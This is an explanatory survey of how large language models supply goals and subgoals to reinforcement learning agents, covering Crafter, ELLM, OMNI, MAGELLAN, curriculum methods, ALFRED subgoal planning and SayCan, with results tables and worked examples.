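# Language models as a source of goals and subgoals in reinforcement learning

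## Why learning agents need goals, and what a language model can supply

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives rewards for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of them. It has produced strong players of board and video games and controllers for robots. But an RL program usually needs far more practice than a person does, and it can fail altogether when rewards are rare. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to reduce the practice needed by using large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. The language model describes goals in words, and an ordinary RL program learns how to reach them.

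### Agents, rewards and goals

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the environment is in some state s. The agent receives an observation o, which may show all or only part of the state, and picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview, defines the agent's aim as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

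That definition doesn't specify where the rewards come from. In Murphy's general picture, the agent holds an internal goal and works out its own reward by comparing its state with that goal. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a|s,g), also takes the current goal g as an input. (If the agent sees only part of the state, o replaces s.) From the same spot, a trained policy walks to the nearest tree if the goal is "collect wood" and to the lake if the goal is "drink water". Using goals this way lets the agent get rewards for reaching g, and learn from them, long before it gets any reward for the whole task, but someone or something still has to choose g.

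### Crafter

Much of the research on this question uses Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft that Hafner (2021) introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*. Each episode takes place in a new random world of 64 by 64 cells. The agent sees its inventory and a window of the world nine cells wide and seven high. It has 17 actions, including moving, sleeping, placing a table, and a general "do" that chops, drinks or attacks depending on what is in front of the agent. Food, water and rest run down over time, and zombies come out at night. An episode ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps.

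Crafter defines 22 achievements, many with prerequisites. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which the agent makes from wood, coal and iron near a table and a furnace. Building the furnace requires stone, mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe, and making the wooden pickaxe requires a table, which is built from wood. The agent earns a reward of +1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, and gains or loses 0.1 for every health point gained or lost.

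Researchers usually report a score in place of the total reward. If s_i is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i, then

S = exp( (1/22) · Σ ln(1 + s_i) ) − 1.

This is a geometric mean, which Hafner chose so that rare, hard achievements count. Raising the success rate for collecting diamonds from 0% to 1% of episodes doubles the term 1 + s_i and raises S + 1 by about 3%. Raising the rate for collecting wood from 90% to 95% raises S + 1 by only about 0.25%. An agent that unlocked eleven achievements in every episode and never unlocked the other eleven would score only about 9%. Hafner's protocol counts every episode within a training budget of one million steps, including the early ones. Five human experts, who knew the rules and had hours of practice, scored 50.5% and unlocked every achievement in only five of their 100 games.

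### What rare reward costs

Reward is sparse when an agent receives it only after a long sequence of correct actions. If a task requires n correct actions in a row, with b choices at each step, an agent choosing actions uniformly at random succeeds with probability 1/b^n per attempt and needs b^n attempts on average. Crafter has 17 actions, so a sequence of 12 would take an average of 17^12 attempts, or about 580 trillion.

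Four evenly spaced subgoals, the last of them the goal itself, divide the task into legs of three actions. Each leg takes about 17^3 = 4,913 attempts, so the whole task takes about 19,652. In general, k subgoals reduce the number of attempts from b^n to k·b^(n/k). Two subgoals would still leave 48 million attempts, while six would leave 1,734. Attempts are also shorter with subgoals. With four, each attempt is three actions long, for a total of about 59,000 actions, which fits easily into Crafter's budget of a million steps.

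The idea is much older than language models. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* proves that, under stated assumptions, splitting a problem can reduce the search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution. If the legs keep a fixed length as the task grows, b^(n/k) stays constant and only the number of legs increases, so the search grows linearly. Montgomery and Durfee (1993), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, credit the result to Korf and Knoblock and extend it to several problem solvers working at once.

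Real tasks often break the assumptions. The agent must be able to recognise when it has reached each subgoal, and to practise each leg from where the last one ended. If every attempt restarts from the beginning, the agent has to replay the legs it has already learned, which in the example raises the total to about 147,000 actions, or more if the replay sometimes fails. Subgoals also help much less when they are unevenly spaced. With legs of one, one, one and nine actions, the last leg alone needs 17^9 attempts, around 119 billion.

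The order of subgoals also matters. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) uses Korf's term "serializable" for subgoals that an agent can reach in some order without undoing an earlier one. Not every set of subgoals is serializable. A Crafter agent that gathers wood for a pickaxe and then uses it for a sword has to gather more.

The count also overstates the difficulty, because in most environments many different sequences lead to the same outcome. Even so, success rates fall steeply in Hafner's data. An agent choosing actions at random collected wood in 24.4% of episodes, placed a table in 4.4%, made a wooden pickaxe in 0.3%, and collected stone, the next step, in 0.0%.

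Even with subgoals, each subtask may be too long for an agent to complete through undirected exploration. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a language model's decomposition of a task is not enough by itself, and that agents also need frequent reward within each subtask.

### Novelty as a substitute for goals

Before language models, the usual remedy was an intrinsic reward, which the designer or the algorithm adds to the task's reward or substitutes for it. It most often rewards novelty. The agent keeps a model that predicts its observations and gets more reward where the predictions are poor, so it tends to seek out what it has not yet seen.

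Seeking novelty helps a little on Crafter. Hafner trained two novelty-seeking agents without the game's reward. RND rewards the agent for inputs on which a small network still predicts poorly, and Plan2Explore plans towards states from which it expects to learn most. They scored 2.0% and 2.1%, against 1.6% for random actions. Both collected wood about twice as often as the random agent and placed tables almost four times as often, but neither ever found iron.

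In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) attribute the weakness to the fact that novelty can be endless and almost all of it useless. Television static and leaves moving on a tree, for example, never repeat the same pattern. Describing the world at a higher level does not solve the problem, because an agent can then spend its time trying every possible arrangement of the furniture.

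A comparison with people supports this diagnosis. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) let adults and children play Crafter for up to 20 minutes with no stated objective or visible score, and trained RL agents for a million steps each. Adults beat the intrinsically motivated agents on every measure of exploration. Agents with a reward built around the game's achievements also beat the intrinsically motivated agents on most measures, which suggests that much of the problem lies in what the agents were rewarded for. Among the human players, information gain (how much new experience each step brought) did not correlate with progress. The researchers suggest this is because a player can gain a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, although most actions do nothing. They also recorded what players said to themselves.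 Children who more often named a goal, such as "I need meat!", explored better, but this correlation comes from a preliminary analysis and did not hold for adults.

### What people bring to an unfamiliar game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied what guides people, if not novelty, in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* by taking familiar meanings away. They built a platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then redrew it in several ways without changing the layout or reward. A different group of 120 people played each version, told only to finish quickly.

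| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Meanings swapped (spikes look like ice cream, the key like a hazard) | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| As with textured space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
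| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All object cues removed together | about 20 | about 40 | about 9 times the original |

The last row probably understates the damage, since many players gave up and the researchers had to raise the pay to keep others playing. Players also behaved differently. Nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did with plain blocks.

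To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to look at, Dubey and colleagues trained a curiosity-driven RL agent on a smaller game with the same kinds of changes. The agent took about as long whether or not objects had recognisable meanings, and needed nearly twice as many steps only when similar things no longer looked similar. On an early pair of such games, people needed about 3,000 key presses for the familiar version and 6,500 for the disguised one, while the agent, which had no prior knowledge of what the objects meant, needed about 4 million for each.

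The table shows that hiding which things were objects hurt people's performance more than hiding what the objects meant. A language model does not supply knowledge of which things are objects, because it reads a text description of the scene, and the program that writes the description has already picked out a tree, a cow and a table.

### The commonsense prior and its limits

In this setting, a commonsense prior is a language model's estimate, learned from text, of which goals and steps are sensible in a situation. For example, Du and colleagues note that chopping a tree makes more sense than drinking one, and that drinking water is a more likely goal than walking into lava. An agent with such a prior can ignore most of its options from the start.

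*VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that pretrained models help RL agents by drawing on the familiar meanings of objects. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, scored clips of an agent's past attempts so that the agent would train more often on the promising ones. The agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers then repeated the Dubey manipulation on the images given to the scoring model, leaving the agent's own input unchanged. Swapping the objects' appearances slowed learning. Replacing the objects with noise patterns cut performance to the level of a standard method that uses no pretrained model.

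A prior of this kind is a guess about a typical world, and the agent's environment may not be typical. *Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) changes Crafter's rules so that common sense misleads. For example, cows may attack, and mining stone may yield something else. GPT-4, a language model, chose the actions itself, with no RL. It scored 8.0% in the ordinary game and 1.3% when both the survival rules and the task prerequisites had changed. With the new rules written into its prompt, it scored 9.2%, so most of the loss came from false expectations. Changing only the terrain made little difference (7.6%). These scores are averages over only nine runs, but the gap between 8.0% and 1.3% is large.

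A suggestion can also make sense in general but be useless at the moment. Fan, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning*, observe that language models often produce subgoals that sound plausible but are infeasible in the environment. A model's confidence is a poor way to spot these subgoals, since language models tend to be overconfident, according to *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

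A good prior does not always help early in training. *PriorZero* (2026) used a language model's preferences to guide a planning agent in four text-adventure games. In two games, the agent reached high returns much sooner than UniZero, a comparable agent without the language model. In a third, UniZero did better at first but later fell behind.

Strong priors can also narrow exploration, in both people and machines. Dubey and colleagues built a small game with a princess in plain view and rewards hidden in the empty space around her. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and they collected only about a quarter as much reward as an agent moving at random.

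### From a situation to a subgoal

Systems that get goals from a language model follow a common sequence of steps, though few use all of them. Suppose a Crafter agent stands beside a tree with an empty inventory. A captioner, a program or model that turns observations into text, describes the grass, the tree ahead and the empty inventory. From this description, the language model proposes a goal, such as a diamond, and breaks it into a sequence of subgoals that starts with wood, a table, a wooden pickaxe and stone. ELLM, the method of Du and colleagues, skips this breakdown and rewards the agent directly for goals that suit the current scene. If there are several agents, the system must also divide the subgoals among them, as the multi-agent system SAMA does. One agent might gather wood while another looks for coal.

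The RL agent pursues its current subgoal through the goal-conditioned policy, choosing every action itself. A completion test checks whether the agent has reached the subgoal, for instance by looking for wood in its inventory, and gives an intrinsic reward if it has. The system revises the plan when a subgoal turns out to be impossible or the situation has changed. Some systems revise the plan before the agent takes its first step. In Fan and colleagues' system, one language model drafts several plans, a second criticises them, and a third rewrites the result where the critic finds fault.

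## Proposing goals from the agent's current situation

ELLM (Exploring with LLMs) prompts a language model at each step for goals that suit the current scene, and rewards the agent when its next action matches one of them. Du and colleagues built it for pretraining without any reward from the game, so what the agent learns in that phase depends on the suggested goals.

### One step of ELLM

A hand-written captioner reads the simulator's state and fills in a template. The caption lists the kinds of objects in view (without counting them), the agent's inventory, and any need that has dropped below its maximum, such as hunger. The prompt contains this caption, a list of verbs the agent can use, two example scenes with suitable suggestions, and the question "What do you do?" Codex, an OpenAI model from 2021, returns short phrases such as "chop tree". ELLM deletes any phrase that the agent has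 already done in the current episode. The remaining phrases, g₁ to gₖ, are the goals for this step.

The agent acts, and another captioner describes the event. In Crafter it simply gives the name of the action, such as "eat cow". The completion test then compares this caption with the goals. It uses SentenceBERT, a language model that converts a piece of text x into a list of numbers E(x), called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If c is the event caption, its similarity to a goal g is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

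Δ(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) / ( ‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖ ).

The intrinsic reward is the highest similarity to any current goal, provided it passes a threshold T:

r = maxᵢ Δ(c, gᵢ) if maxᵢ Δ(c, gᵢ) > T, and r = 0 otherwise.

Identical phrases have a similarity of 1. Because the formula takes the maximum, the agent can earn the full reward by reaching any one goal on the list. An ordinary RL algorithm (DQN in these experiments) then updates the policy.

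In an example with invented numbers, the agent is facing a tree, with grass and a cow nearby. The language model generates the goals "chop tree", "chop grass" and "attack cow", but ELLM drops "attack cow" because the agent has already done it in this episode. The similarity threshold for a reward is 0.9. When the agent chops the tree, the caption "chop tree" has a similarity of 1.00 to the first goal and 0.70 to "chop grass", so the reward is 1.00. On the next step, the model generates the same goals, and ELLM now drops "chop tree" as well. If the agent chops the tree again, the best remaining match is "chop grass" at 0.70, which is below the threshold, so the agent receives no reward. With a threshold of 0.5, it would have received 0.70 for the goal "chop grass" even though it had chopped a tree.

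The deletion step was essential. When Du and colleagues let the agent earn the same reward repeatedly, it learned a few easy goals and kept repeating them. Giving the policy the list of current goals as an input did not help significantly during pretraining. The researchers suggest that an agent can often infer from the scene what ELLM will reward.

### What the Crafter agents learned

Du and colleagues changed Crafter's rules for their experiments. They replaced the general "do" action with combinations of verbs and nouns, because "do" already contains a good deal of common sense. This raised the number of actions from 17 to 260 and let the agent attempt nonsensical ones, such as drinking a tree. They also made the agent's attacks stronger and reduced the materials needed to build a table. Undoing these last two changes made little difference and didn't alter the ranking of methods. The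 larger set of actions probably matters more, because it adds many nonsensical actions that a commonsense prior can rule out, so ELLM's lead might well be smaller in the standard game.

In the altered game, ELLM agents unlocked about six achievements per episode. An oracle that rewarded exactly the valid goals reached nine, and every novelty-seeking method stayed below three. One of those methods rewarded the agent for each combination of verb and noun, sensible or not, the first time in an episode that the agent carried it out on the right object. This method had the same rule against repeats as ELLM and a more exact completion test, so its low score is good evidence that the language model's choice of goals accounts for much of ELLM's lead.

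The choice was far from perfect. Du and colleagues sorted both the goals that the model suggested and the goals for which agents actually received rewards:

| Kind of goal | Share of suggestions | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Ignores the context (mining stone without a pickaxe) | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Violates common sense (mining grass) | 16.4% | 32.4% |
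| Impossible in the game (making a path) | 5.0% | 0% |

Some mistaken suggestions never earn a reward because the agent can't carry them out. The game has no action for making a path, for example. But ELLM counts "mine grass" as done whenever the agent tries to mine while facing grass, even if nothing happens. Nonsensical goals are often easy to complete under this rule, so their share of the rewards was twice their share of the suggestions.

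The two example scenes in the prompt also contained seven of the 15 different good actions that the model proposed. Du and colleagues tried another prompt with only two example suggestions and longer instructions. The share of good suggestions fell from 64.9% to 34.1%, and nonsense rose to 54.8% of rewarded goals. Even so, the agents did about as well in pretraining, which suggests that agents can tolerate many useless goals as long as useful ones keep appearing.

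The language model can also fail to suggest a useful goal. It never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, so ELLM did not reward the agent for making one, even though getting stone, iron and diamonds all depends on it. Du and colleagues propose combining ELLM with a novelty reward, or adding past achievements and facts about the game to the prompt.

These results also relied on captions taken directly from the simulator, which a robot would not have. To test ELLM without them, Du and colleagues trained an event captioner on 847 human descriptions and 900 synthetic ones. It wrote full sentences, such as "You built a sword out of wood", so they lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5. The reward then missed 11% of achievements on average. It missed every case of chopping grass, because people had described the result (collecting a sapling) rather than the action. False rewards were a bigger problem,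 because goals that shared a word were hard to tell apart. For example, chopping a tree often earned the reward for chopping grass too. ELLM's performance dropped but remained fairly good over three training runs.

Du and colleagues tested whether pretraining helped agents learn seven later tasks, including attacking a cow, making a wooden sword and planting two saplings in a row. Fine-tuning, which continues training the same network on the new task, worked badly for every method, including the oracle. Agents often forgot everything they had learned, even how to walk up to objects. Du and colleagues suspect that rewards were so much rarer in the new task that the agent came to treat its old behavior as unsuccessful. They got better results by training a new agent from scratch and replacing half of its random exploratory actions with actions from the pretrained policy. With this approach,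 only ELLM had some success on all seven tasks. Its best version also received the list of subgoals for each task, so part of its lead may come from that list.

### Open-ended and yes/no questions

An open-ended question lets the model name goals that nobody thought to list, but the model can also leave out something essential, as it did with the pickaxe. The alternative is to list every possible goal and ask about each one separately. ELLM then accepts a goal if the model gives "Yes" a higher probability than "No". This way every goal is considered, and the program can store and reuse each answer. But it only works when someone can write down the whole list, and the number of questions grows quickly. Ten objects and 20 places to put them require 200 questions.

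Du and colleagues used yes/no questions in Housekeep, a simulated home in which a robot has to put misplaced objects where people would keep them. They chose four rooms with five misplaced objects each, and asked text-davinci-002, an early GPT-3.5-era model, whether each object belonged in or on each piece of furniture. The correct answers came from a survey of people. The model recognised 85.7%, 87.5%, 50% and 66.7% of the correct placements in the four rooms, and rejected 87.6% to 94.0% of the wrong ones. Some of the answers counted as errors were reasonable, such as putting a vase on the living-room table.

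The model rejected about nine in ten wrong placements, but wrong placements far outnumber right ones, so those it accepted still gave the agent many wrong goals. Even so, in three of the four rooms, ELLM agents put more objects in the right place during pretraining than novelty-seeking agents did. The gap was widest in the first two rooms, where the model's answers were most accurate. This suggests that better answers produce better agents, but four rooms are too few to establish this. Fine-tuning worked here, unlike in Crafter, probably because the later task closely resembled the pretraining goals.

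### Learning progress and interest

ELLM doesn't track what an agent has learned across training, so a goal the agent has reached in thousands of episodes counts as new at the start of the next one. With hundreds or thousands of possible goals, a system needs a better way to divide practice time.

A common answer is to practise the goals on which the agent's success rate is changing. This change is called learning progress. Goals that the agent has mastered show none, and neither do goals that are still far too hard. However, an agent can make progress on endless trivial variations, such as collecting three pieces of wood, then four, then five. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, therefore combine learning progress with a language model's judgement of which tasks are interesting. Their method works as follows:

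1. Test the agent on every task at regular intervals, and correct its success rate t for luck: t_norm = (t − t_random) / (1 − t_random), where t_random is the success rate of random actions.
2. Keep a running average of t_norm, called p_recent, and a running average of that average, called p_gradual, which changes more slowly.
3. Rescale both with f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p)), which magnifies changes at low success rates.
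4. Compute the learning progress, LP = |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|.
5. Turn these values into sampling weights that favour the tasks with the most progress.
6. Multiply the weight of every task that the language model labels boring by 0.001, and rescale the weights into probabilities.

The rescaling in step 3 has a large effect. If p_gradual is 5% and p_recent is 10%, the learning progress is 0.18. If they are 80% and 85%, it is only 0.008, about 23 times smaller. Because step 4 takes the absolute value, the agent also returns to tasks it is starting to forget.

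Zhang and colleagues tested this in a version of Crafter without hunger or enemies. They treated 15 of the game's achievements as interesting and added 90 boring tasks, which repeated those achievements with a number attached, such as "collect 7 wood". They also added 1,023 dummy tasks that always counted as failures. The other test environments were BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and AI2-THOR, a realistic 3D kitchen. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counts as learned once its success rate reaches 20%, or 60% in the kitchen.

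| How the system picks tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks (of 15) | Crafter, all tasks | BabyAI (of 1,364) | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 4 | 2 |
| OMNI | 14 | 82 | 8 | 13 |

OMNI agents also learned more of the boring tasks, although they rarely practised them. Making an iron pickaxe, for example, requires collecting wood several times.

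In Crafter, identifying boring tasks was fairly easy for the language model (GPT-3), because one of the three worked examples in its prompt followed the same pattern that Zhang and colleagues had used to make the boring tasks. The example marked "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" as boring for a player who could already collect wood. OMNI also beat learning progress alone when the boring tasks were combinations or rewordings of interesting ones, so the method does not depend entirely on that pattern.

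The kitchen experiment was more open-ended. GPT-4 received lists of what the agent could and could not yet do, proposed new tasks, and wrote the code that checked for success. For example, after the agent failed to pick up an apple and to open the fridge, GPT-4 proposed picking up a knife, slicing a potato and finding the coffee machine. The comparison favors OMNI, though, because the other two methods drew their tasks from random sequences of up to ten conditions, most of them too hard. Each method was also scored only on tasks it had sampled itself, so a system that proposes easier tasks will score higher.

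*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) also had language models write the environments. One model reads a sample of past tasks, both learned and failed, and describes a new one. Another writes the simulated world and its reward in Python. A check then compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it is not interestingly different. An RL agent starts from the policy for the closest solved task and trains on the new one. In one run with a simple wheeled robot, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at six, and the check rejected one. After an agent failed to push a box across a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the box.

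Removing either the archive or the requests for interesting tasks made the tasks less varied. But Faldor and colleagues also measured progress by the number of solved tasks that a language model rated as interesting, which favors a system built to generate tasks that such a model would rate that way. The program that decided whether an agent had succeeded agreed with human judges only 72.7% of the time, so some of the 16 successes may not be real.

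### Whether models choose as people do

OMNI assumes that language models have absorbed a human sense of what is interesting. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption with a potion-brewing game. On each of 144 turns, the player picks one of six potions and tries to guess its recipe, which has two or four ingredients in a fixed order. Nobody tells the player which potions to learn, and the game is followed by a surprise test on all of them. The researchers compared 175 people with five models, running each model 50 times.

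People spread their attention over almost all the potions. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B preferred the easy two-ingredient potions more strongly than people did, and more often picked the same potion twice in a row. GPT-5 and Qwen3 brewed more potions correctly than people during the game but did worse on the test, because they had mostly repeated recipes they already knew. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated potions about as often as people and scored almost perfectly on the test, but its choices were still less varied than theirs. Asking the models to reason step by step helped some of them learn more recipes but did not make their choice of goals much more like people's. The results were similar when invented words replaced the potions and ingredients.

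This casts more doubt on OMNI's assumption than on its results. The models in the potion game chose their own goals using only the history of play. OMNI instead gives the model an explicit list of what another learner has mastered, and its learning-progress filter removes finished tasks even if the model would suggest them again. Molinaro and colleagues also point out that matching human choices is not always desirable.

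In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave Qwen3-4B, a small language model, a folder of files and let it set its own tasks over many runs. It often repeated a task, sometimes because it had not recorded that the task was finished and sometimes because it had saved the result without saying what the task was. Many of its ideas were standard programming exercises, such as a calculator, a password generator, and several programs for checking perfect and square numbers. Its tasks varied most when it was asked to record the task, its actions and the outcome together. The paper reports these observations without measurements, and a larger model might do better.

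### Predicting learning progress

OMNI measures progress by repeatedly testing the agent on every task. With 25,000 goals, a single round of tests would take at least 25,000 episodes. Updating a goal's success rate only when the agent practises it takes fewer episodes, but misses how that practice affects similar goals. Experts can sort the goals into groups and track progress on each group, if they know how to divide the goals.

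Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, train a language model to predict the success rates instead. The goals come from a fixed list, and the agent is itself a small language model that chooses actions and learns by RL. A separately trained copy of that model reads a goal g, and a small network on top of it outputs C(g), the predicted probability of success. After each episode the system knows the outcome r, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It trains the predictor on recent episodes to minimise

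−[ r ln C(g) + (1 − r) ln(1 − C(g)) ].

This loss is small when the prediction is close to the outcome. Since the model represents similar goals in similar ways, an episode spent on one goal also changes the predictions for its neighbours. The system keeps older versions of the predictor, and estimates learning progress by comparing the current version with the one from N updates ago:

ALP(g) = | C_now(g) − C_old(g) |.

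It then picks some goals at random and the rest in proportion to their ALP. The share of random picks falls from 100% at the start to 20%.

In a made-up example, suppose the prediction for growing a lion has risen from 0.15 to 0.35, the prediction for picking up a carrot has risen from 0.97 to 0.98, and the prediction for an impossible goal has stayed at 0. Their ALP values are 0.20, 0.01 and 0. If these were the only three goals, about 95% of the non-random picks would be the lion goal.

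Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text game in which the agent grows plants with water, feeds plants to herbivores, and feeds herbivores to carnivores. Of its 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible because something necessary was missing from the scene, and only about 25 (0.1%) involved growing a carnivore. After 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN agents succeeded at least 90% of the time in every category of possible goal. No other method did this without expert help. On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's predictions were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for the method that updated only practised goals. Its error was larger for carnivores, at 0.30.

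A version with groups defined by experts learned faster still, partly because it explores differently. It first picks a group at random, and carnivores are one of five groups, whereas MAGELLAN's random picks land on a carnivore goal about once in 1,000 tries. MAGELLAN's predictor also can't detect progress until the agent has had some successes. When Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals with new ones while the agent was making no progress on anything, MAGELLAN had no advantage over the simpler methods. It helped when they made the switch while the agent was learning to grow carnivores, because it treated the new carnivore goals as similar to the old ones and kept practising them.

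### Progress on one goal as a step towards another

Even a perfect measure of past progress can lead an agent to practise the wrong goal. In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) show mathematically that practising the goal with the most progress is the best choice only if all goals matter equally and practice on one neither affects performance on the others nor makes them easier to learn later. Past progress also can't help the agent choose among goals it has never reached, because it is zero for all of them.

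Their method uses a language model before training starts to estimate how much learning each goal s would help with each other goal t, as a number C(s,t) between 0 and 1. These numbers form a network of links between goals. The downstream value of practising goal m is

D(m) = Σₜ w(t) · max over paths from m to t of [ κ^(length of path) × product of the C values along it ],

where w(t) is the importance of goal t, the sum covers only goals the agent hasn't yet mastered, and κ (at most 1) reduces the value of longer paths. The system then gives each goal a score of |LP(m)|^ρ · [ w(m) + α·D(m) ], where ρ and α are settings and w and D are first put on a common scale.

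Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the target is to hold 64 pieces of wood and κ = 0.9. If the language model gives the link from 32 to 64 pieces a value of 0.9, holding 32 has a downstream value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the link from 16 to 32 is 0.8, and there is no better path, holding 16 has a value of 0.9² × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.58. When the agent makes progress on either goal, it now practices that goal more, even if it has never reached the target.

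The language model also names goals that, if mastered, would suggest the agent is ready to try a harder one. The system picks one of these goals 10% of the time, picks a random goal 10% of the time, and uses the score to pick a goal the other 80% of the time.

Pappalardo and colleagues tested this on 256 written goals in Craftax, an expanded version of Crafter, with about 1.5 billion steps of training. When only one goal counted, the results were as follows:

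| Target | Full method | Learning progress alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 44% | 2% |
| Hold 64 wood | 17% | 0% |
| Place a furnace | 79% | 0% |

On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both methods finished at a similar level, but the full method reached it sooner. Agents that practised only the target scored zero on all four. These results are averages over five runs that varied a lot. The comparison also puts learning progress at a disadvantage, because every goal except the target has an importance of zero in this setting, so it cannot favour one stepping stone over another.

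Most of the gain came from the downstream values. The wood target also shows a weakness in judging goals by interest. OMNI's prompt directs the model to dismiss "collect 3 wood" as boring once the agent can collect wood, yet agents learned to hold 64 wood by first learning to collect smaller amounts.

When all 256 goals counted equally, the full method learned a little faster than learning progress alone but ended at about the same level. The gap was larger for an agent that could use its behaviour for one goal while pursuing another. That agent reached an average success rate of 31.3% with the full method and 25.5% with learning progress alone.

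## Breaking a task into ordered subgoals

The methods described so far choose among goals that an agent might practise. When someone has already set the task, the language model is instead used to turn one instruction into a sequence of subgoals. A sequence that sounds sensible may still require an object that isn't in the room or a skill that the agent doesn't have.

### Prompting for a sequence

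ALFRED is a collection of more than 20,000 written household instructions, set in the same kitchen simulator that OMNI used. Carrying one out takes about 50 actions on average. In *Few-shot Subgoal Planning with Language Models*, Logeswaran, Fu and colleagues (2022) used ALFRED to test whether a language model could plan these tasks from a handful of examples, with no further training.

They defined a subgoal as one of seven actions, such as "pick up" or "heat in", paired with one of 80 types of object. Their standard prompt contains 22 solved examples, each written as an instruction, an equals sign and a list of subgoals. The prompt ends with a new instruction and an equals sign, and the model then writes the list of subgoals. If the instruction is to move a heated slice of apple to a table, a good list is "slice apple, heat in microwave, put in dining table".

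Even with the examples, a model can produce subgoals outside this vocabulary, so the program that reads out the model's answer enforces the limit. It uses beam search, which extends several candidate plans in parallel, a word or part of a word at a time, and keeps the ten most probable. At each step it discards any continuation that could not become a valid list of subgoals. The agent can therefore use the terms in all ten finished plans, though the plans may still be wrong.

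GPT-J and GPT2-XL often generated the right plan but ranked it too low. On 800 test instructions, the ten plans from GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, included the reference plan 71.1% of the time, but the reference plan ranked first only 36.1% of the time. For the smaller GPT2-XL, the figures were 58.5% and 23.3%.

One reason is that language models tend to repeat what is in the prompt. For the instruction "Place a martini glass with a fork on it on the table", one candidate plan ended at the table and another at the sink. When some of the examples mentioned a sink, the wrong plan had a log-probability of −2.4 and the right one −4.3 (higher means more probable). Without those examples the figures were −13.7 and −9.1, which put the right plan ahead. Logeswaran and colleagues corrected for this by also running the model backwards. If τ is the instruction and h a candidate plan, the new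 score is

½ log p(h | τ) + ½ log p(τ | h).

The second term is low for the sink plan because an instruction about a table is improbable given a plan that ends at a sink. With this score, GPT-J ranked the reference plan first 47.8% of the time. In earlier work, a much smaller model fine-tuned for the same task reached 41.9% with 779 examples and 61.0% with 7,793.

Some mistakes can't be fixed from the text alone. For example, a model given only the instruction "Look at the book under the lamp" can't tell whether the room has a floor lamp or a desk lamp. Logeswaran and colleagues added a second re-ranking that uses information from the environment. They had an agent with a ready-made controller try the model's plans for 1,000 instructions, recorded which plans succeeded, and trained a small network to score a plan given the instruction and the agent's current map of the room. After each subgoal,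 the agent drops the candidates that don't match what it has done so far and scores the rest again. In the apple task, the model ranked a side table and a shelf as the likeliest destinations. The room had neither, and the re-ranking moved the dining table to the top.

| Source of the subgoals | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Language model's first choice | 19.8% |
| Re-ranked using the environment | 23.9% |
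| A planner trained on all 20,000 or so annotated examples | 29.6% |
| Reference subgoals | 37.2% |

Re-ranking closed about a quarter of the gap between the model's own plans and the reference plans. It can only reorder the ten candidates, so it cannot help when the right plan is not among them. The last row shows that the same controller failed at nearly two-thirds of the tasks even with correct subgoals, which limits what better planning could achieve here.

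### Multiplying usefulness by the chance of success

The re-ranking network learns from the success or failure of whole plans. A finer-grained alternative is to estimate, for every skill the agent has, whether it would work right now. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built this into SayCan, a system for a one-armed robot in an office kitchen. The robot has a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". At every step SayCan computes

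score = p(description | instruction, skills used so far) × p(success | current state, skill)

and the robot runs the skill with the highest score. SayCan then adds the description to the prompt and scores all the skills again, until "done" wins.

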